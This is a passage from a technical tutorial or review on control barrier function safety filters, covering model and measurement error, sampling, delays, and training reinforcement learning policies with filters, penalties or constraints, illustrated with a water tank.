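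An engineer who knows that the outflow never drops below 0.3 can restore the original limit by requiring ḣ ≥ −αh + 0.02, with ḣ still calculated from the model. The cap on inflow becomes 0.3 + 10αh, and the level never passes 5 metres. However, when the outflow really is 0.5, the level stops short of that limit, at 4.8 metres with α = 0.1 or 4.96 metres with α = 0.5.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, use a margin that does not require the size of the disturbance in advance. They consider a disturbance d that adds to the action, such as a pump that delivers more than its order. It changes ḣ by a·d, where a = gᵀ∇h again lists how much each part of the action raises ḣ. Their filter requires

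ḣ ≥ −αh + ‖a‖²/ε,

where the designer chooses the positive number ε. A disturbance of size δ can lower ḣ by at most ‖a‖δ. Completing the square shows that ‖a‖²/ε − ‖a‖δ is never less than −εδ²/4, so h never falls below −εδ²/(4α). This holds for every δ, although the designer still needs a bound on δ to know how large the excursion could be.

In the tank, the wrong outflow acts like an extra inflow of 0.2. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the formula allows an excursion of up to 5 centimetres. The true excursion is zero, because ‖a‖²/ε is 0.02, exactly enough to offset the extra inflow. The formula is looser because it also covers systems in which the action has less effect on h.

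Alan and colleagues also let ε grow with h, which makes the margin small deep inside the safe set and larger near its edge. They simulated a 2-kilogram pendulum balancing upright under a disturbing torque of up to 0.75 newton metres. The pendulum left its safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with two versions that included the margin, although the theorem guaranteed only h ≥ −0.1, where h is 1 when the pendulum is upright. The version with a varying ε let the pendulum move closer to the edge than the other did. The guarantee holds for disturbances that enter through the actuators and stay within the bound. The same group has also tested the method on a heavy truck.

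### Actions held between samples

With α = 0.5 and a level of 4.7 metres, the filter caps the tank's inflow at 2 cubic metres a minute. If the controller holds that inflow for 3 minutes, the level rises 45 centimetres, to 5.15 metres, even though the model and the measurement are perfect. The filter then stops the pump, and the level takes another 3 minutes to return to 5 metres.

To find the longest safe interval, let T be the time between updates and hₖ the margin at the latest sample. While the pump holds the highest allowed inflow, h falls at the constant rate αhₖ. At the next sample,

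h = hₖ − αhₖT = (1 − αT)hₖ,

which is nonnegative exactly when αT ≤ 1. With α = 0.5, the controller must update at least every 2 minutes.

This rule limits how much a large α can reduce the overshoot caused by model error. With 2-minute steps, α cannot exceed 0.5, so the outflow error causes an overshoot of at least 4 centimetres unless the designer adds a margin.

In systems less simple than the tank, h can start to fall faster between samples. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, handle this with the condition

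ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + cT/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

which the action must satisfy at each sample. The constant c bounds how quickly the fall of h can accelerate in any state that the system could reach before the next sample. In the tank c is zero, and the condition reduces to the barrier condition with α = γ/T, hence αT ≤ 1. The proof covers the time between samples as well as the samples themselves. Breeden and colleagues show that the margin cT/2 is at most half of the one they derive by keeping the continuous-time condition true throughout the step. In simulations of a vehicle steering around an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new attitude, their conditions let the controller complete tasks that an earlier, more cautious condition prevented.

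A *zero-order* barrier avoids derivatives altogether. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, predict h at the next sample and require

h(next) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) + δ.

This is the discrete-time condition with a buffer δ that covers the time between samples. The buffer must be at least the product of the steepest slope of h, the highest speed of the state and T. For the tank with one-minute steps, this rule gives 15 centimetres, although the tank needs no buffer.

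The action appears in this condition whatever the relative degree, because braking now changes the distance at the next sample. But with steps of 0.1 seconds, full braking at 5 m/s² changes that distance by only 2.5 centimetres, so a filter that uses h = D could still let the car reach a state from which it cannot stop in time. Tan and colleagues' definition excludes such an h by requiring an allowed action at every state, but the designer still has to check that this requirement is met.

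A designer can also allow the system to leave the safe set slightly. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves under mild assumptions that, for any chosen enlargement of the safe set, a small enough sampling error keeps the system within the enlarged set. Faster sampling reduces the error.

### Orders that arrive late

Now suppose the filter works continuously with α = 0.5, but each order reaches the pump 2 minutes late. The tank fills at full flow, and the filter sends its first reduced order as the level passes 4.7 metres. The level is at 5 metres when the pump receives that order, and it peaks at 5.15 metres 2 minutes later.

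The usual fix for delay is to apply the barrier condition to a predicted state. The filter uses the current level and the commands already sent but not yet in effect to calculate what the level will be when the new command takes effect. At 4.4 metres it predicts 4.7, so it starts reducing the flow at a level 30 centimetres lower than it would without the prediction, and the level never passes 5 metres.

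*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) proves that applying the filter to the state predicted for the end of the delay preserves invariance if the delay and the model are exact. The commands sent before the filter started must also keep the system safe until the first filtered command takes effect. The paper treats prediction errors as an input disturbance, which makes a larger set invariant instead of the original one. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) extends prediction to limits that depend on both the state and the action. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) handles a known delay when actions are held constant between samples, and simulates the backup manoeuvre with the same hold as the real controller.

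### Errors in the measured state

If the tank's sensor reads 10 centimetres low, the level settles at 5.10 metres whatever the value of α. A constant sensor error shifts the limit by the size of the error, so a larger α does not help here, although it reduced the effect of the wrong outflow.

Many controllers cannot measure the whole state and have to estimate part of it. A robot may estimate its position from wheel or leg movements, a car from camera images, and an inverter has to estimate the grid's frequency. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a barrier condition for an estimate x̂ that lies within a known distance ε of the true state. As van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, sets it out, the action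 must satisfy

ḣ(x̂, u) ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + (L₁ + L₂‖u‖)ε.

L₁ and L₂ bound how quickly the terms of the barrier condition can change with the state, with L₂ applying to the term that contains the action. In the tank, L₁ is α and L₂ is zero, so the condition lowers the limit by ε.

The margin can be harder to satisfy in other systems. One example is the braking car with h = D − v²/10, α = 0.5 and speeds up to 20 m/s, when its speed estimate may be wrong by 0.5 m/s. Under full braking the margin is up to 2 m/s: 0.5 for the error in −v, 0.5 for the error in the effect of the brakes and 1.0 for the error in αh. Full braking makes ḣ zero, so the condition holds only if the estimated h is at least 4 metres. Below that, the quadratic program has no solution. The formula adds the first two errors as if they were independent, but they cancel under full braking, so half of the 4 metres is unnecessary.

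The guarantee holds with certainty if ε is a true bound. Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the method with backup sets and ran it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. The bound for a learned perception module usually comes from test images, so it may not hold for scenes the tests left out.

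Van Dolderen reduces the margin by using a smaller ε where the robot can see well and by estimating L₁ and L₂ separately for each part of the workspace. In a narrow gap, the filter can also leave out the largest of these estimates while it slows the robot down. In simulation, these changes made the filter up to 68.5 percent less conservative than the original method, and the robot passed through gaps that had blocked it before. The guarantee applies only when the filter uses all the estimates. Even then, the estimates come from sampled pairs of states, which can miss the steepest change.

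### Tests with growing estimation error

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a margin with two adjustable parameters and proves that the original safe set stays invariant for small estimation errors. Larger parameters give stronger guarantees but can make the action fluctuate sharply after tiny changes in the state.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares such margins with filters that look for one action that is safe in every possible state. These filters can stall a robot in front of an obstacle. If the robot might be slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, neither steering left nor steering right is safe in both cases.

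Their first alternative calculates the worst case only for the part of the condition that does not contain the action. After choosing an action, the filter can check whether the error in the remaining part is small enough for the proof to apply. Their second alternative replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network's estimate of the margin and has no formal guarantee. They simulated 1,000 quadrotor flights past an obstacle, using a model with 12 state variables. The table gives their results at the higher of two error levels.

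| Filter | Collisions or other breaches (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Computation per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 17.7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Fixed margin, small parameters | 15.5 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Fixed margin, large parameters | 3.8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| One action safe in every possible state | 0 | 2.0 | 45.28 |
| Worst case without the action term | 0 | 0 | 2.27 |
| Learned margin | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

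Rober and colleagues then tested the learned margin on a four-legged robot crossing a space with two obstacles. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 percent, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with the standard barrier and in all 10 with the learned margin. This evidence is only empirical, and ten trials are few. Even if the starting positions had been random, ten trials without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 percent at 95 percent confidence.

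Falsified sensor data differ from ordinary estimation error because an attacker can choose the error. A measurement-robust filter still works if the false reading stays within ε of the true value, but the attacker's error may exceed an ε based on the sensor's normal noise. The defence therefore has to start before the filter, with independent sensors or an estimator that compares readings with the model. For example, if a tank's level reading stays constant while more water flows in than out, the sensor is faulty or someone has altered its data. Rober and colleagues cite earlier work on safety filters for linear systems under sensor attack.

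### Estimating the error while the system runs

A fixed worst-case error bound guarantees safety if it is correct, but it restricts the policy as much on ordinary days as on the worst one. The guarantee also depends on describing the error correctly. According to *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), existing robust barriers typically assume an explicit model that is linear in the action, with uncertainty in a specified form. Several methods measure the error during operation to reduce the safety margin.

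A *disturbance observer* compares the motion predicted by the model with the motion measured by the sensors. In the tank, where the level rises 2 centimetres a minute faster than predicted, it would correct the model by that amount. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) puts both the observer's estimate and a bound on its remaining error into the barrier condition. Suppose a simple observer's error shrinks at a rate of 1 per minute, and the outflow drifts by at most 0.01 cubic metres a minute each minute. Once the initial error has died away, the remaining error in the predicted rise is at most 0.1 centimetres a minute, so with α = 0.1 the necessary distance from the limit falls from 20 centimetres to 1 centimetre.

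The result is guaranteed only if the disturbance changes as slowly as the designer assumed. If the outlet valve closes suddenly, that assumption fails, and the small margin is not enough until the estimate catches up. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* that early observer methods mostly handled disturbances that enter through the same channel as the action, while later designs also handle other disturbances.

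*Adaptive barriers* apply when the form of the model is right and only some of its constants, such as the tank's floor area, are unknown. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) estimate each constant during operation and compute a certified bound on the estimate's error. They simulate the backup manoeuvre with the estimated values and tighten the safety conditions to allow for errors within the bounds. They prove safety under input limits, even when the unknown constants affect how strongly the actuators act. This guarantee is also certain, but it does not cover effects that the equations leave out, such as a leak that grows with the water level.

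A *Gaussian process* can represent an error of unknown form. It is a statistical model that gives a predicted error μ and a standard deviation σ for every state, with a small σ near recorded data and a larger one elsewhere. The filter then requires

ḣ + μ − kσ ≥ −αh,

where k sets the confidence level. If σ is 1 centimetre a minute near the tank's limit, k = 3 and α = 0.1, the level stops about 30 centimetres below the limit even when μ is exactly right. Data from that region, which plant records rarely contain, would reduce the loss. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on whether the real error varies as smoothly as the statistical model assumes. Zhao and colleagues also report that the method scales poorly to systems with many variables.

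Neural networks can learn more complicated errors. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the difference between the modelled and the real ḣ, assuming that h remains a valid barrier function for the real system. In simulation, they changed a Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15 percent without updating the filter's model, and the vehicle left its safe set. After ten experiments, each followed by retraining on all the data collected, the corrected filter kept it inside. On a real Segway, data from three runs were enough to improve safety. The networks had no error bound, so the result is empirical.

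Two papers from October 2026 attach probabilities to such corrections. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, use a neural model to learn disturbances such as wind or a payload on an aircraft, and conformal prediction to estimate how wrong the model may be. The filter restricts the controller more when that uncertainty is high and less as data arrive. The safety guarantee has a probability bound and assumes that the dynamics and the path are smooth enough, although Pan and colleagues promise safety "at all time" in their abstract.

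*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts with a list of candidate margins and compares each with the observed difference between the predicted and the actual h. For each margin, an e-value measures the evidence that the difference exceeds the margin less often than a chosen rate. If the margin is too small, the e-value is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5 percent. The filter can therefore check the e-values after every step and adopt the smallest margin that passes. In the simplest version of such a test, certifying a rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 steps in a row without an exceedance, or about five hours with one-minute steps. A rate of 1 percent would still allow about 14 exceedances a day. Not every exceedance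 takes the system out of its safe set, but the filter no longer guarantees that none will.

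## Training a policy with the filter in the loop

A designer can train a policy first and add the safety filter afterwards, or let the filter correct the policy's actions during training as well. Either way, the filter keeps the system in the safe set while the filter is running, if the assumptions of its proof hold. The choice affects how well the policy performs, what it can damage while learning, and what happens if someone later removes the filter.

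### Adding the filter afterwards

Suppose the tank's policy is trained without a filter and learns to fill the tank just before electricity becomes more expensive at 6 a.m. It starts filling from 4 metres at 5:54 and reaches 4.9 metres at 6:00. The operator then installs a filter with α = 0.1 per minute, which cuts the flow from the first minute, so the level at 6:00 is only 4.45 metres. Training rarely included a level this low when power was expensive, so the policy's output there may be poor. A policy trained through the filter could have learned to start filling 23 minutes before the price rise, early enough to reach 4.9 metres.

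*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) calls this problem policy-filter mismatch. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which a policy trained without regard to the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system oscillate.

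### Which action the critic learns from

Many learning programs train a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy. The critic estimates Q(x, u), the future reward of taking action u in state x, and the program shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. With a filter, each step has two actions, the one the policy proposes and the one the filter sends to the plant. At 4 metres, the policy may propose an inflow of 2.0 cubic metres a minute while the pump receives 1.5, and the reward depends on the 1.5.

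*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two designs. In one, the filter is part of the environment. The program records the action the policy proposed, such as 2.0, with the reward that followed, so the critic learns the value of *proposing* 2.0. The learning algorithm needs no changes, and the filter can be a black box.

In the other design, the network and the filter together form the policy, which never chooses an unsafe action. The program must therefore pass every new proposal through the filter before evaluating it with the critic. It can record the executed action, 1.5, so that the critic learns the value of that inflow to the tank.

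Either action can be the right one to record, but mixing the designs causes errors. If the critic learns only from executed actions but is then used to evaluate raw proposals, it has no data on inflows above 1.5 at this level. If it overestimates the value of those inflows, the policy moves further into the forbidden range, and no new experience corrects the estimate.

Algorithms that use the probability of each action, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are easier to use with the environment design. If the proposals are spread symmetrically around 1.5, half of the executed inflows are exactly 1.5, so the executed actions have no ordinary probability density, although the proposals still do.

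### Why the gradient disappears

At 4 metres, the filter turns every proposal between 1.5 and 2.0 into 1.5. Suppose the best inflow is 1.2 and the policy proposes 2.0. A slightly lower proposal would still result in an inflow of 1.5, so the gradient is zero and the policy does not improve. This happens in both designs. With the filter in the policy, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is zero. With the filter in the environment, the true value is the same for all these proposals.

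Random exploration helps only slowly. If the proposals scatter around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 6 in 1,000 fall below 1.5, where the policy can learn that less flow is better.

With several actuators, the projection removes only part of the gradient. When a single barrier condition is active, differentiating the filter's formula gives

∂u/∂uₚ = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖²,

where a is again gᵀ∇h. This matrix deletes the part of the gradient that lies along a and passes the rest. In the two-pump tank, suppose the critic's estimate rises by 3 for each extra unit of flow from the first pump and by 1 for the second. The policy receives the gradient (1, −1) instead of (3, 1). It learns to move flow from the second pump to the first, but it gets no information about the total. If there are as many independent active conditions as actuators, the whole gradient disappears.

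Ju and colleagues restore the missing part with an *anticipation loss*, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered action. Under an exact projection, and apart from exploration noise, the gradient of this loss lies along a, the direction that the projection removes. In the tank, the loss moves the proposal from 2.0 towards 1.5, and the critic's gradient can then lower it to 1.2.

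Their filter also has a slack variable, which replaces ‖a‖² in the formula with ‖a‖² + σ²/λ, where σ measures the uncertainty of the safety estimate and λ is the penalty on slack. The slack lets some of the gradient along a pass through, but the filter no longer enforces its condition exactly. Tabas and Zhang's gauge map avoids losing the gradient because it is one-to-one.

Ju and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot. A learned network estimated whether the robot would stay upright over the next half-second, and the filter acted on that estimate. Under action noise and pushes, the robot completed more runs than with ordinary PPO or a neural barrier filter. Doubling the horizon tended to worsen the results because the estimates became harder to learn and too cautious. The main experiments do not separate the effects of the anticipation loss and the new safety estimate.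 Because the safety estimate is learned, it provides no hard guarantee.

### Learning from the corrected policy

An early design moved the policy itself towards the executed actions. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined a standard learning algorithm with a discrete-time barrier filter and a Gaussian process that estimated the model's error. In their example, a car's policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it. An ordinary algorithm starts its next update from the proposed collision, when it should start from the detour.

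Cheng and colleagues therefore add all earlier corrections to the policy's output and filter the sum. If the tank's policy proposes 2.0 in the first round and the filter subtracts 0.5, the next round starts from 1.5. Calculating the earlier corrections exactly would require storing every earlier policy, so a second neural network learns to approximate their total. An error in that network cannot make the system unsafe, because the filter still checks the final action, but it can invalidate the paper's bound on how much performance an update may lose.

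The safe set stays invariant with probability 1 − δ if the filter never needs slack, and bounded slack again allows a bounded overshoot. The proof assumes that the designer already has a valid safe set, and the paper uses only sets with flat sides. The paper suggests a margin of two standard deviations, which gives 95 percent confidence at a single state, but the guarantee requires the error bound to hold at every state the system visits.

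The first simulation was of a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 percent, but the pendulum never left the safe region during training. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of that region. The filter no longer intervened by the last policy.

In the second simulation, the policy controlled the fourth of five cars in a line, with a minimum gap of 2 metres. The filtered car kept that gap throughout, while cars collided in almost all trials without a filter. With one of the two learning algorithms, the filtered car stayed safe even though it never learned to drive well, so the filter's protection did not depend on successful learning.

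### Whether filtering costs performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the best performance a policy can reach. They prove this for a *perfect* filter, which they define using the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure with probability one. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in that set. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes a proposed action that is already safe.

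The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value V. If the policy itself must choose safe actions,

V(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and x′ is the next state. If the policy may propose anything and the filter φ corrects it,

V(x) = max over all uₚ of { r(x, φ(x, uₚ)) + γ E[V(x′)] }.

As uₚ ranges over all actions, φ(x, uₚ) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The maxima in the two equations are therefore equal, and because γ is below 1, the equations have the same unique solution. The best filtered policy thus achieves the same return as the best safe policy, and a filtered policy that is within ε of the best return in training stays within ε when deployed with the same filter.

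The proof also covers a filter that switches to a backup controller instead of projecting onto the nearest safe action, as long as it leaves all safe proposals unchanged. The choice between projection and switching can still affect how quickly the policy learns.

The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a system and a filter that do not change over time, and an initial state inside the largest safe set. That set may not exist if, for example, the disturbances follow a normal distribution, because arbitrarily large disturbances are then possible and there may be no state from which failure has probability zero.

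The theorem describes the end of training and gives no rate of progress. It extends a learning algorithm's convergence proof to training with the filter if the algorithm's other conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. Such proofs exist for methods that store values in a table, but generally not for training deep networks. A policy stuck at 2.0 because its gradient is zero therefore does not contradict the theorem.

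### What a restrictive filter costs

Most barrier filters are not perfect, even when h describes the largest safe set. With α = 0.1 and the level at 4 metres, the tank's filter cuts a proposal of 2.0 to 1.5, although another minute at 2.0 would raise the level only to 4.15 metres. In discrete time, the filter with η = 1 is perfect for this tank because it allows every action that keeps the next level at or below 5 metres, while smaller values of η forbid some safe actions.

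The proof can be adapted to such filters by replacing the safe actions with those the filter allows. If the filter leaves allowed actions unchanged, the best filtered policy is also the best policy that uses only allowed actions. The operator loses the extra reward that safe actions forbidden by the filter could have earned.

With α = 0.1, the tank takes 30 minutes to fill from 4 to 4.95 metres, although full flow would take just over 6. More training cannot remove this delay. A safe set that is too small can reduce performance far more. If the policy earned its reward only while the level was above 4.9 metres, a filter that stopped the tank at 4.8 would reduce the reward to zero. The theorem does not limit this loss, so the claim that safety does not reduce performance applies only to a filter that permits every safe action.

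Oh and colleagues tested approximations of a perfect filter on a simulated two-wheel-drive robot. The robot had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and drive fast around a circle inside a square wall in the other. Its observations had 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, too many for a grid calculation, so they trained a neural network to learn the safe set and a fallback policy. One filter relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and accepted the proposed action only if the robot could come to rest.

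The filter with the simulated fallback had no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter had some violations because its estimate contained errors. Final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered policy. On the circle task, the simulated fallback also sped up learning, since the robot spent less time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

These results support the practical method more than the theorem, because nobody knows the best safe reward for these tasks. The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 or 150,000 simulator steps. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps. An operator who wanted to train a task policy on a real plant would have to obtain the fallback policy first.

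### Tuning the policy and the filter together

Training can also reduce the stalls that a filter causes. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulate the filtered system from many starting states and measure how far it stays from its target. They then differentiate through the filter's formula to jointly adjust the original controller, the slope α and the weights that define the nearest safe action, while keeping the safe set fixed.

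Throughout the optimisation, the original controller must stabilise the system without the filter. Chen and colleagues write this requirement as a set of inequalities and use an update that never violates them, provided it starts from a stabilising controller and takes small enough steps. If the optimisation is stopped early, the original controller therefore still stabilises the unfiltered system, although the filtered system may stall.

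They tested the method on a point moving in a plane. With one round obstacle, the initial filtered system had a stable resting point at the obstacle's edge, which trapped some paths. This resting point provably cannot be removed, but training made it unstable, and every simulated path then reached the target. In a harder test with five elliptical obstacles and a surrounding box, the initial system had three stable resting points away from the target. After training, all remaining resting points away from the target were unstable, and every sampled path reached the target.

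To keep the formula simple, Chen and colleagues merge the limits into one barrier function,

h = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ).

The merged function h is never larger than the smallest hⱼ, so the merged set lies inside the original one. h can be below the smallest hⱼ by up to log(M)/β, where M is the number of limits. A larger β reduces this gap.

The guarantee about the original controller applies to linear systems with linear controllers. The tests used a two-by-two matrix as that controller, so they do not show that the method works for a neural network. The results also come from sampled paths, which cannot prove that every starting state leads to the target.

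### Reliance on the filter

A policy trained behind a filter that prevents every accident collects no data on accidents. In *Guided by Guardrails*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a robot past one obstacle to a goal, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision. The policy trained behind a barrier filter learned to reach the goal. When the experimenters removed the filter, the simulated robot drove through the obstacle, and a real four-wheeled robot drove into it. The critic had assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle because the robot had never entered them during training and received the penalty.

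They also trained a policy while gradually reducing the filter's share of each action to zero. This policy learned first to reach the goal and later to avoid the obstacle, and by the end it almost never came close enough to activate the filter. It also worked on the real robot without the filter. But it learned avoidance only after the filter had weakened enough to allow collisions, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

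A third policy, trained without a filter, still failed to reach the goal after the experimenters added one. It had not learned the task before then, so this result is little evidence of how adding a filter would affect a competent policy.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aim to train a policy that can run without the filter. During training, they filter every action and add two terms to the reward. One penalises the amount by which a proposed action violates the barrier condition, and the other penalises its distance from the filtered action. These penalties discourage the policy from proposing 2.0 when the pump will receive only 1.5.

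The filter uses a simplified model in which the policy sets the velocity directly. Yang and colleagues prove that, with time steps of length Δt,

h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(0) − μ/(αΔt).

The last term allows for the curvature of h and shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The proof assumes that αΔt is positive and at most 1, and that the filtered system stays in some bounded region. It covers only the filtered system, not the policy on its own.

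They compared four ways of training a simulated point to reach a goal among obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter running (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward terms | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Extra reward terms only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it did worse than the policy trained without it, probably because the latter had experienced collisions and their penalties. The policy trained with both the filter and the added reward terms did much better without the filter, but most of that improvement came from the reward terms. A policy trained with the reward terms alone succeeded in 91.9 percent of layouts, and the 0.8-point difference between the two is within the sampling error. When the experimenters added random disturbances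 to the motion, the combined policy succeeded in 91.7 percent of layouts without the filter, and the reward-only policy in 87.6 percent.

Yang and colleagues also ran policies trained this way on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without the filter. They left it out because the robot's state estimates are noisy and its computing power is limited. The robot walked around obstacles when its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The hardware tests are demonstrations and do not give a failure rate.

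A policy can therefore work without its filter after suitable training, but an operator who needs a hard guarantee has to keep the filter running. In the simulation, removing the filter raised the best policy's failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent.

A policy that relies less on the filter is safer, because the filter's model may be wrong. In the earlier example, where the model had the wrong outflow, a policy that kept proposing full flow held the tank at 5.2 metres, above the limit. A policy that had learned to level off at 4.8 metres could have stayed within the limit despite the same error.

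## Penalties and constrained training compared with filters

Designers can rely on penalties or constrained training instead of a filter to keep a policy within its limits. Both methods are easier to set up, but neither checks an action before the actuators receive it.

### The weight on a violation

Let cₜ be 1 if the system breaks the limit at step t and 0 otherwise. Training with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

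J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λcₜ) ],

where rₜ is the ordinary reward and the weight λ is the price of a violation, in units of reward. The cost cₜ can also measure the size of the violation. Tabas and Zhang, for example, add up the amounts by which all the limited variables exceed their bounds.

Suppose running a plant close to a limit earns 10 more a day than running well below it, but breaks the limit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each day. If each violation carries a penalty of λ, the expected penalty is λ/1,000 a day, so the optimal policy runs the plant close to the limit whenever λ is below 10,000. With λ = 5,000, perfect training produces a policy that breaks the limit about once every three years.

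With λ above 10,000, the optimal policy stays away from the limit, but the learning program has to learn this from experience. A 500-day training run close to the limit has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ chance, or about 61 percent, of containing no violation. If none occurs, the training data contain 10 more reward a day and no penalty, so the policy learns to run close to the limit however large λ is.

A large λ also makes the reward noisier. With λ = 20,000, running close to the limit gains 10 on most days but occasionally loses almost 20,000, for an average loss of 10 a day. The standard deviation is about 630 a day, so it takes roughly 16,000 days of data for the average loss to reach twice its standard error. Tabas and Zhang describe the same dilemma, in which too low a λ gives the policy no incentive to stay within the limits and too high a λ may keep training from converging.

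Penalising the approach to a limit gives the learning program more data than penalising only violations. Suppose running close to the limit earns an extra 10 per day but takes the plant past a warning level on 1 day in 10, and the plant never passes that level otherwise. A penalty above 100 per warning makes running close unprofitable, and 500 days of running close would produce about 50 warnings. However, the designer has to know that warnings precede violations, and the penalty also discourages running close on days that would have ended safely.

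### Training with a budget

Constrained training replaces the price of a violation with a budget d:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d.

The usual method turns λ into a Lagrange multiplier, which the program adjusts during training. It alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ with

λ ← max(0, λ + α(ĉ − d)),

where ĉ is the cost measured in recent runs, d is the budget for the same length of time and α is here a step size. Violations above the budget raise the price, and violations below it lower the price.

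If the plant is allowed one violation per 2,000 days on average, the best policy runs close to the limit on half the days, chosen at random. The designer doesn't have to guess the multiplier, because it is the penalty per violation at which running close to the limit and running farther from it score equally, in this case 10,000. But this policy still breaks the limit once every 2,000 days on average.

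In theory, a budget of zero would be a hard constraint, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But the program estimates the average from a finite number of runs, and 61 percent of 500-day runs close to the limit would give an estimate of exactly zero.

Violations also occur while the multiplier adjusts. If λ starts at zero, the plant runs close to the limit every day and exceeds its budget by 0.0005 violations a day. With daily updates and α = 1,000, λ rises by about 0.5 a day on average, so it takes roughly 20,000 days and 20 violations to reach 10,000. With α = 100,000, a single violation raises λ to almost 100,000. The policy then stays away from the limit for about 1,800 days while λ falls by 50 a day, and then runs the plant close to the limit again. If the designer stops training while λ is low, the deployed policy will keep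 running the plant close to the limit.

### A barrier term in the reward

Engineers also use "barrier function" to mean a penalty that grows without bound as a system approaches a limit. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) add such a penalty to the reward for a policy that sheds load, disconnecting customers to help the voltage recover after a fault.

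Once the fault has cleared, the voltage must return to at least 80 percent of nominal within 0.33 seconds, 90 percent within 0.5 seconds and 95 percent within 1.5 seconds. The policy can disconnect up to 20 percent of the load at a bus, which is a node of the grid, at any one time. During training, the program subtracts a multiple of

B = Σᵢ 1/(Vᵢ − Vₘᵢₙ)²

from the reward. Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i as a fraction of nominal, and Vₘᵢₙ is the bound in force, which rises in steps from 0.7 to 0.95. The program makes random changes to the neural network's weights, simulates the results and moves the weights in the directions that earned the most reward.

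The term B only changes the score during training. Unlike a control barrier function, it does not restrict the next action. Once the network is running, nothing calculates B or blocks an action that would take the voltage below its bound.

Vu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the voltages almost surely stay within their bounds. They reason that training keeps the expected reward from falling to minus infinity, so B must stay finite, and that B would become infinite if a voltage crossed its bound. The last claim is wrong for a reward calculated at separate time steps. B is infinite only if a voltage exactly equals its bound at one of those steps, and it has the same value at equal distances on either side. With a bound of 0.95, a voltage of 0.90 adds 400 to B, and so does a voltage of 1.00. The bound also jumps, so a constant voltage of 0.85 is acceptable at 0.4 seconds but a violation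 at 0.6 seconds.

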